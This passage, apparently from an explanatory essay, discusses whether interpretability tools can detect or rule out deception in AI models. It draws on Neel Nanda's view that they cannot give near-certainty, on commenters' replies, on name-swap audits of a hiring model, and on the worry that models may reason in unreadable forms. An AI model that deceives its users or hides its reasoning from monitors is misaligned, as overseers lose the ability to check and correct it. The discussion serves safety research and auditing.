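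Neel Nanda, who took part in the Google DeepMind study, answers that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about. He argues that if autoencoders are a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. He accepts that they can suggest hypotheses. Another participant in the discussion asks Marks whether auditors will often face a shortcut they can't isolate by collecting or creating more data, given that interpretability also takes a lot of work. Creating that data is easy for many text cues, such as names.

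### Can interpretability rule out a hidden fault?

In a broader argument, the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda writes that he no longer believes examining a model's internal activity will one day provide near-certainty that it isn't deceiving its users. Some people hope it will, since false behavior seems easier to produce than false thoughts. But today's tools miss things, and there is no independent record of a model's reasoning to check their findings against, so even a long search that finds no sign of deception can't show that there is none. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that he now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as one safeguard among several, especially for investigating strange behavior.

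Some replies to the essay argued for a lower standard of proof. One commenter argued that auditors only need to tell whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, not find every trace of it. Another suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. A third responded that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that a feature might not mean quite what its name suggests, so people could overestimate how much they understood.

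An auditor can test whether a hiring model uses applicants' names by swapping the names and measuring the result. This is much easier than the task Nanda considers hopeless. His objection applies fully if she wants to certify that the model uses no improper cue of any kind, because neither editing inputs nor inspecting the model's internals can cover every possibility.

Other commenters thought Nanda relied too heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, an alternative he had called promising, because they expected future models to reason in forms that people can't read. OpenAI's results for Astra, published the following year, strengthen that objection. They weaken one of the main alternatives to the internal tools, though they don't make those tools any more accurate.
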